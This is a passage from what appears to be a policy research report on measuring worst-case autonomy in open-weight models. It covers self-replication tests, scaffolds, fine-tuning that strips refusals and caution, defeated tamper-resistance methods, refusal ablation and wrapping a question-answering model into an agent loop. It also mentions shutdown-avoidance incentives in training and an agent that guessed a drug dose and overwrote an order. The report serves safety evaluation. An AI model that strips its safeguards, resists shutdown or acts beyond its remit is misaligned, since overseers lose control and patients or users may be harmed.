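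The model clearly matters. All 32 systems in the follow-up used the same scaffold, and 21 of them failed every time. Success also tended to rise with a model's score on a general benchmark (correlation 0.69). *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) covers a narrower skill, writing a program that copies itself, using the same prompt for every model. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters wrote a program that still worked two generations later. None of the 18 models that the researchers ran in compressed form on local hardware did. A scaffold can let a capable model use its abilities, but it may add almost nothing to a weak one.

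### Scaffolds written after release

The Fudan results also show that an ability can go unnoticed for months. Pan and colleagues conclude from the models' release dates that some may have been able to copy themselves as early as June 2024, six months before the team published its first demonstration. Nobody changed the weights in between. A developer that tested one of those models on release day with a scaffold that did not bring out the ability would have reported that the model lacked it.

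Some failures in the Palisade tests look fixable with better software. Qwen3.5 122B gained full control of the second machine in 30 of its 47 runs but finished in only nine. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the later copying stage to file transfers that timed out and records that overflowed the context window, rather than to limits in the model's ability. If a later scaffold prevented every failure after the break-in, the success rate would rise from 19% to 64% with the same weights. That is an upper limit, since some of the failures probably had other causes.

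Outsiders may already have produced a gain of this size for a closed model. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source kit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its scaffold, against an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, and the official score comes from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

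Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to account for scaffolds that may be built later, but the allowance need not always be large. METR's comparison suggests that a model tested in a good scaffold may gain little from a more elaborate one. Scaffolds also suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Companies tune their scaffolds to their own current models, so an older open-weight model might gain little from newer scaffolds.

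This variation is a reason not to multiply every released score by the same factor. A factor large enough for Astra's score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold would greatly overstate GPT-5.5's gain on GAIA.

### A model designed not to act

Rules that favour tools over agents work only if the tools are not turned into agents. The hardest case for them is a system designed to be unable to act on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes such a design, the Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine answers questions with probabilities, averaging over all the plausible theories. The system is meant to help people design experiments and to act as a guardrail by estimating whether an action proposed by another AI could cause harm.

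Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could give the system agentic properties by deliberately modifying it. The guardrail role suggests how little modification a simple version might need. A system that can estimate the probability that an action will cause harm can also estimate the probability that it will achieve a goal. A scaffold could list several possible actions, ask about each, and carry out the one with the highest probability:

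next action = the a that maximises P(goal | events so far, a)

It would then add the result to the record of events and ask the Scientist AI again. An ordinary language model could supply the list of actions. The Scientist AI would still only be answering questions, but the combined system would be pursuing a goal.

Once the weights were public, the developer could no longer spot and cut off customers who asked long series of such questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting narrow agents' affordances as a safeguard, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides what to connect it to. An outsider could also leave out the harm estimate, which is meant to make the design cautious.

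The design would still remove one source of risk. If the system has no goals of its own, an agent built on it pursues only the goal a person typed in. The danger would then come from people who want to cause harm or who describe their goals carelessly, rather than from a model that has acquired goals nobody intended. That is a gain in safety, but it concerns propensity, which a capability threshold would not measure.

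Nobody yet knows how capable the converted system would be. Bengio and colleagues rely on inference methods that researchers have used only for narrow problems, with neural networks much smaller than today's leading models. The converted system could also be slow, because choosing among ten actions at each of 200 steps would take 2,000 predictions. Someone who just wanted an agent would probably download a model that its developer had already trained to be one.

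Only answering questions would probably not be enough for an open-weight Scientist AI to count as passive under Aguirre's definition, because a short program that asks it questions in a loop is a very modest modification. Its developer would have to run it in such a loop and measure how long a task it could complete.

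## Does trained restraint survive fine-tuning?

The argument for testing worst-case capability assumes that anyone with a model's weights can train away the restraint its developer trained into it. Many experiments support this assumption for refusals of harmful requests. Far fewer examine the habits that limit autonomy, such as asking permission, staying within the task and accepting interruption, and the most relevant of these has more complicated results.

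### How easily refusals come off

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds the examples did not cover. They also removed most of the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with 100 examples or fewer, although developers use thousands or millions of data points for safety training.

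By 2026 people without a research background could do the same. Financial Times reporters removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their story in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In tests the reporters ran with Alice, an AI safety company, the altered Llama answered questions about poisons that the original refused to discuss, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The reporters tested the models' willingness to respond, but not their capability to give correct answers.

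WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, counts over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with one particular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The count leaves out other techniques and may include many versions of the same original. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR that the work once took a senior data scientist and now takes a laptop costing about $400. Alice sells safety testing, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but the reporters' own ten-minute attempt supports his claim. The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models altered with it 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the trained restraint from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

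Most of those 13 million downloads required no fine-tuning by the downloader, so an adversary can get a model without refusals using almost no resources. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before running its own worst-case tests.

### Losing restraint by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that training on harmless, widely used datasets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. Training models to be better agents has the same effect. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of each of three small open-weight models on demonstrations of harmless web browsing and another copy on harmless coding examples. They then tested the agents on ordinary and harmful tasks. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

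| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 6% → 3% |

Hahm and colleagues describe the rise in completed harmful tasks as misalignment, but a model can complete more of them either because it refuses less or because it has become more skilled. After training, Qwen2.5 refused harmful web tasks more often but still completed four times as many, probably because its skill had improved. The coding results are clearer evidence of lost restraint, because refusals fell in all three models. The size of the drop varies considerably. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two closed models on the same coding data through their developers'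 services, refusals fell from 20% to 3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40% to 37% in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Refusals may be fragile partly because they depend heavily on a response's first few words. Every refusal by the original Llama in the web tests began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues made the retrained agent begin each response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22% to 10%. They then built a program to search for better opening phrases. The phrases it found restored many of the refusals and lowered ordinary performance by about 2%. But the phrase is part of the scaffolding, so people running their own copies can leave it out.

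An agent can also lose restraint without further training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents built on five language models on three benchmarks, with and without "skills", which are written procedures for ordinary work that an agent can consult. With skills, the agents did better at harmless tasks, but they also took more actions that broke safety requirements when the request was harmful. Skills written by human experts had this effect too, so a company that gives its agent well-written procedures may make it less cautious.

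### Asking, staying in scope and stopping

These studies all measure how a model responds to harmful requests. The habits that limit autonomy matter most when the request is legitimate and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is told to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but is not told the new dose. Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. Refusing would not have helped the patient much either. A careful agent would have looked for guidance or asked.

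This request comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Plaut ran 19 open-weight models on it as released. All of them usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their safety scores ranged from about 1.2 to 1.8, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 2.6. These models, which are small or mid-sized by current standards, had little trained caution for an outsider to remove.

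Plaut therefore put the caution in himself. He trained four of the models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that each model learned to prefer the safer attempt. He then trained them again to prefer the more helpful attempt, and measured how much of the caution was left:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. With invented scores of 1.5 for S_help, 2.5 for S_safe and 2.34 for S_both, persistence would be 84%. Plaut's average was also 84%, and individual results ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gains from helpfulness training.

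Plaut's finding that caution survived helpfulness training seems to contradict Hahm and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in what the training rewarded and in which habit they measured. Plaut presents his result as a new line of inquiry, and he has not ruled out that the caution survived because the training was too weak to change much.

The experiment also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the caution. Helpfulness training only mildly discouraged asking, since an agent that stopped to offer the user clear options typically scored 2 out of 3 for helpfulness and one that went ahead typically scored 3. Someone who wanted an agent that never asked could reward it directly for going ahead. The first stage of Plaut's experiment suggests that this would take little data or computing time, because examples drawn from 72 tasks changed the models' behaviour dramatically and each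 training configuration took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Nobody has shown that similar training would remove the caution, though it would be surprising if it did not.

Research on accepting interruption is mostly about how to train agents to do it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a problem with simple rewards. If training penalises an agent for refusing a shutdown request, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from making the request. If training rewards acceptance, the agent has a reason to provoke requests. The paper proposes changing the agent's training goal, first by letting it refuse without penalty, so that it has nothing to gain from avoiding requests in ways that would lower its reward. One version of the proposal would have the agent pass the goal on to any new agents it creates. The proposal does not prevent someone who downloads the agent from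 training it towards a different goal.

Evidence on staying within scope is thinner still, so the claim that fine-tuning removes these habits is mainly an inference from refusals. The inference has some support because developers train both kinds of habit late, by similar methods, and a person with the weights can repeat those methods with the opposite reward. It is weaker because a refusal is a single decision that begins with recognisable wording, while caution involves judgements over many steps and may be part of what makes an agent competent. An agent that stopped checking which file it was about to delete would be worse at its job, so training for skill might preserve some caution.

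People also have different motives for removing different kinds of restraint. Thousands want models that do not refuse, and some users find an agent's questions tiresome. Few would deliberately train an agent to resist being switched off, since they are usually the ones who would switch it off. The main threat to an agent's habit of accepting shutdown is probably accidental loss during fine-tuning. Unfortunately, research on accidental loss has mostly measured refusals.

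### Training a model to resist training

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024). Its method, TAR, first scrambles how the model represents dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. It then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the safeguard survives real ones. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps, each of which updates the weights once.

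Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, using the inventors' published models. For RepNoise, they ran the original attack five times, changing only the order of the training examples. In the best runs at two of the settings, the protected model became almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR had reduced a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to about 25%, the level of guessing. After repeated attacks, the best runs scored above 60%, close to the original model. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks more reliable.

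A defender who reports the average run, or a single run, will overstate the protection, because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89% of the time. Worst-case capability is defined as a maximum for the same reason.

TAR's protection also damaged the model, reducing its score on school maths problems from 74% to 5% and on a programming test from 55% to 21%. The model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Customers would not want such a model, and a test might find it harmless only because it was damaged.

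Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers describe durability the way safe-makers do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or a cutting torch. A claim about a model's safeguards needs to state similar limits on the attacker's skill, tools and time, which together form an adversary budget. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that defenders often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the strongest resistance to hold up in outside testing lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps.

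Even a safeguard that withstood every kind of fine-tuning could be bypassed in other ways. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone running a model at home can manipulate its prompts or internal signals without changing its weights, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Leaving text out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, obtained much stronger resistance to fine-tuning by keeping dangerous material out of the training data from the start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The simplest filter removed about 8% of the documents by discarding any that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. A more selective filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided which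 to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. Such an attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, although it soon undid a safeguard added after training.

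The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a document in the prompt supplied it. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's handling of such text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. How well filtering works also seems to depend on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.

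Hazardous biology suits filtering because it has its own vocabulary, which lets a program find it, it makes up a small share of the training text, and the model's other abilities hardly depend on it. Replacing the filtered data may also be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more, so they expect good data to be the bottleneck. The hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might cost more.

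Long-horizon planning meets none of these conditions. No keyword list would identify the documents that teach a model to divide a job into parts, notice a failed step and try another way. They include bug reports, software project histories, repair manuals, lab notebooks and hobby forum discussions. A filter broad enough to catch them all would probably discard a large share of the training data. Developers also strengthen planning later by training models on coding and tool-use tasks. Omitting that stage would produce a weak agent, and anyone with the weights could try to add that training back.

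Replacement data for planning is also easy to obtain, because teaching a model everyday tasks such as booking a flight requires no secret expertise. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmless demonstrations that other researchers had published, and its success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%. Programming tasks are especially convenient because a computer can check many of the answers.

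Removing examples of reckless or disobedient behaviour from the training data may not strengthen a model's restraint. When other research teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for propensities, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Filtering might also make an agent less cautious, since one that has never read about a botched deletion might have less reason to check before deleting.

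### What would weaken the premise

Let R be the cost of removing a restraint while keeping the model's abilities, and T the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. The adversary's budget, B, still has to stay below T. Testers should ignore the restraint if R is far below B, but they have to count it if R is above B, because the adversary could not afford to remove it. If R were close to T, the premise that the adversary can remove the restraint would fail for any sensible budget.

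Current safeguards fall far short of that standard. Removing refusals takes minutes or costs less than a dollar. Defeating TAR took a few repeated runs, although the resulting model was poor. Filtering the training data comes closest, but a dataset costing a few hundred thousand dollars is still within the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its adversary. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and nobody knows how much more fine-tuning the protection would withstand.

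Nobody has published a comparable figure for the habits that limit autonomy. A useful test would give an independent team a stated budget to train a model to stop asking permission, with as many attempts as the budget allowed, and then check whether the model could still do its work. If several teams failed to produce a working model that no longer asked permission, a developer would have a good case for counting the restraint in a worst-case test.

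Even if the habit of asking survived fine-tuning, it would limit an open-weight model less than a hosted one, because the user's scaffold can approve every request automatically. Automatic approval would not provide missing information, such as a metformin dose, but it would be enough for most of the questions a coding agent asks before it runs a command.

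## How is worst-case capability measured?

To measure worst-case capability, a tester modifies a model the way an outsider might and records what the modified copy can do. The fullest public example is the study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. In their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original. They used it on biology and cybersecurity but not on autonomy, so anyone setting an autonomy threshold has to work out how much of the method applies to autonomy.

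### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's researchers played the adversary described earlier, a skilled team with a seven-figure budget. They used the company's most effective reinforcement-learning methods.

The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

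OpenAI then trained the model to answer biology questions using a web browser, because it had found earlier that browsing raised scores on biology tests. The training data combined public question sets with its own. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI also built a synthetic dataset for that skill.

Fine-tuning raised scores greatly on some tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. Someone who saw only the zero could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

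For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to chain many steps together.

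The team compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level in its safety framework for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge in biology | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
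| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Behind | Within the noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |
| Four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
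| Professional hacking challenges | Behind | Not compared |
| Cyber ranges | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused in these tests, so the team had no refusals to remove, and the browser produced useful information only 4% of the time. The team also tried training on successful examples from a stronger model, and a scaffold that proposed several actions at each step and picked the best. Neither added more than four percentage points.

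Another way to get more out of a model is to let it try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts are independent, α is 1, which gives the 89% in the earlier example of ten attempts with a one-in-five chance each. If α is 0.5, the same ten attempts give only about 51%. Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results, the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might do this when searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to break into a live system unseen.

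Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology but did not significantly advance it, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The argument about absolute risk is that the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make was generally no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This argument depends on OpenAI's rating of o3 being correct.

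### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method before running the final experiments. METR saw an early draft, details of the training data and preliminary results from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had first tried the procedure on. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's own breakdown adds up to eight: five of its seven recommendations on elicitation, two of its six requests for further tests, and one of its three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the remaining recommendation, a low-priority safeguard.

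METR classed six of the recommendations as highly urgent and counts five of them as implemented. One was to check ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures. Because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, ProtocolQA might decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and re-ran every model. METR also asked for training data closer to that benchmark, clearer assumptions about the adversary, and refusal rates from before and after fine-tuning.

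The sixth urgent recommendation was to have clear criteria for a High rating, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure. Outsiders can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but cannot tell what score would have changed its rating.

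METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication. METR says the process did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

OpenAI also did not ask METR about actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights, possibly without intending any harm.

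### The missing test of autonomy

OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement, the category in its framework closest to autonomy. To be rated High, a model must help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss and the version without refusals on five benchmarks of programming and research work, and both were clearly below that level.

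Wallace and colleagues expected little gain from further fine-tuning because the model's ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks. The cybersecurity results offer some support for this. Most of the failures there came from weak general agentic skills. The model misjudged how long commands would take, handled tools badly and gave up too early on promising approaches. Long unsupervised jobs require the same skills, and more training on hacking puzzles did not improve them much.

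However, that experiment did not target those skills. The team trained the model to solve 264 puzzles, which is a poor way to teach time management across a day's work, and did not try rewarding it for finishing long and varied jobs. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of cybersecurity practice than about how much agency someone could add with training designed for that purpose.

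Later evidence weakens the expectation that a model which has had a lot of agentic training will gain little from more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose scores rose across the company's tests as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. But the run used about 10,500 processors over four weeks, which a seven-figure budget would probably not cover.

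The size of the gain also depends on how much agentic training a model has already had. Hahm and colleagues' small Llama model had received little, and fine-tuning it on harmless demonstrations raised its odds of success on ordinary web tasks about fourteenfold. If METR's curve applied to those tasks with b equal to 1, the model's time horizon would also have risen about fourteenfold. This estimate is rough because the tasks varied in length and the original score was close to zero. Even so, the result shows that OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss does not carry over to an open-weight model whose developer skipped agentic training.

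OpenAI's judgement was reasonable for gpt-oss in August 2025, mainly because the model was so far below the threshold that even a large gain might not have pushed it over. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would need to test how much capability fine-tuning adds.

Few developers have published tests of this kind in any domain. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Reflection AI assessed Beam for loss of control with a different kind of test. Its audits give the model opportunities to misbehave and record whether it takes them, which measures propensity, and anyone with the weights can try to change that. The company rates the risk as "Limited" because it sees no material loss of people's ability to audit what the model has done, measure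 its behaviour before release, or intervene in what it does.

An autonomy version of malicious fine-tuning could follow OpenAI's two stages. The team would first reward the model for carrying on without asking, where OpenAI rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The team would then train the model on long jobs that a computer can check, such as repairing software, and keep a separate set of longer jobs for the final test. This would give a time horizon for each training budget. In biology, researchers have to use stand-ins for realistic questions, which would be dangerous to publish. Long programming jobs are mostly harmless, so testers could measure autonomy directly and let others repeat the work. The shortage of long tasks would still limit how high a horizon they could measure.

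### Tampering as a test

Malicious fine-tuning both removes a model's restraint and adds abilities. Other tests require fewer resources and measure only the abilities that a model's safeguards hide. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. They saved copies at several points in the process and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

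The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Suppression method | After suppression | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

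A tester who only tried prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on no more than 128 examples restored nearly all of it. TAR was more resistant, but it left the model barely able to write fluently, as other researchers had found.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues therefore suggest tampering as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, which would also be useful for testing closed models. They checked this against an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so the estimate was too low for the other five. They also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation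 in how well the attacks worked, which suggests that a few different kinds of attack can replace a long list.

All of these models came from one small original, and the experiment recovered knowledge that the original already had. Tests of autonomy could differ because the model may never have had the ability being tested. Tampering should reveal what a capable agent can do if its developer trained it to hold back, but if the model never learned to plan over long jobs, the tester has to find out how much training it would take to teach it.

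Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that lets a developer measure how much its safeguards are hiding. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability as

effective capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of harmless questions on related subjects that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions it answers. The safety gap is how much effective capability rises when someone removes the safeguards. For example, if a model has 85% accuracy and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, its effective capability is about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05). If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, its effective capability becomes about 0.81, so the safety gap is about 0.77.

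Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, both as released and with their safeguards removed. The released versions typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped versions with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Effective capability depends on both compliance and accuracy, so it rose with size in the stripped models but stayed low in the released ones, most of which refused nearly every dangerous request. A regulator who tracked only the released versions would have seen almost no trend.

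Caution could also hide gains in autonomy. Claude asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, so if a developer trained each new model to be both more capable and more cautious, the typical unsupervised run might not get longer. A tester would need to remove the caution before comparing the models.

The toolkit also shows how much the removal method matters. Fine-tuning made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. Refusal ablation, which finds the internal signal associated with refusing and removes it from the weights without training, left their quality almost unchanged. If agents respond similarly, a tester who used only fine-tuning could damage the model and so underestimate its worst-case capability. *A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as successful only if the model both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability.

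Standard tools for comparing attacks and defences are still new. *TamperBench* (2026) collects both in one framework and measures harmfulness and general ability, using benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for general ability. An autonomy rule would need to test whether the altered model can still complete long jobs, which refusal rates and exam questions don't measure.

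### What a worst-case test can miss

These procedures each yield a lower bound, because outsiders may find something that the testers did not try. Wallace and colleagues list several gaps in their own testing. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had improved hacking agents with software that tracks progress and hands parts of the job to sub-agents. Their training data covered only some of the relevant skills. An outsider could also try to restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Casper and colleagues add that tests of tampering concentrate on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, compressing them or removing parts of them.

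Measurement error can also inflate the result. If a team tests twenty modified versions of a model and reports the highest score, part of that score is probably luck. Teams can avoid this by choosing the best version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Wallace and colleagues did this in cybersecurity, using a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and saving the professional challenges for the final test.

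Testers also have to decide whether to report a model's average attempt or its best one. In one of Reflection AI's biology tests, which required an agent to work with software over many steps, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh of 13 open-weight models. When only the best of its three attempts at each problem counted, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. The average is the better guide to how an agent performs with one chance, while the best-of-three figure is more relevant to a user who can run the job several times and recognise a good result.

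Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it probably was, which counted against releasing it. The underestimate matters if the law considers how much a release adds to what people can already download, but not if it sets a fixed threshold in hours, because only the model under test is measured against that threshold.

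Testers cannot rule out that future methods will bring out capabilities their tests missed. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that the developer's tests do not show but that a small modification could bring out. They say researchers understand these overhangs poorly in open-weight models.

### Setting a safety margin

Engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect, and Che and colleagues recommend the same attitude to testing AI models. For an autonomy threshold of T hours, a rule could require

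W_test × e × u × g ≤ T

where W_test is the highest time horizon that the testers obtained, e is an allowance for elicitation methods they did not try, u for measurement error, and g for progress in outsiders' methods over the period that the rule covers.

The factor e is the hardest to estimate, but testers can roughly estimate it from their own results. Suppose they try four ways of modifying a model and measure horizons of 2, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.5 hours. Without the best method, they would have reported 2.9 hours, which is too low by a factor of about 1.2. The next untried method might add as much again. This estimate will be too low if all four methods have the same weakness, so it would be better to have an independent team attack the model with its own methods, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Che and colleagues.

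Suppose also that the upper end of the margin of error is 1.5 times the measured value, and that outsiders' methods improve by a factor of 1.3 over a year, as in the earlier example. The adjusted horizon is then 3.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 8.2 hours. The model narrowly fails an eight-hour threshold, although nobody has made it work for even four hours. Multiplying the factors is cautious because it assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction by the full amount. A rule-maker who found that too strict could ask for more tasks, which would reduce u, or more testing, which would reduce e. Either would lower the adjusted horizon, so the developer would have a reason to pay for a better test.

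Benchmark percentages can't be handled this way, because a score of 60% cannot double. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with o3, whose margin below the High threshold varied by subject. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High. In biology, METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, so finding gpt-oss roughly level with o3 left little margin for gains from methods that OpenAI had not tried.

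Developers can also use a margin to identify models that do not need expensive testing. If the released version scores 20 minutes and the threshold is eight hours, fine-tuning and scaffolding together would have to raise the horizon 24-fold, which is more than the rough fourteenfold estimate for the small Llama. If the released version scores two hours, a fourfold gain would be enough, and the developer should have to run the full test. OpenAI reasoned this way about self-improvement but did not say how far gpt-oss was from the threshold or how large a gain it would have considered possible.

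METR prefers that developers publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, a developer could update them regularly, provided the public or outside reviewers see the new values before any test that uses them. The three factors need to follow the same rules, because lowering u from 1.5 to 1.4 in the example above would have let the model pass.

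## What does it cost to train an open model to act on its own?

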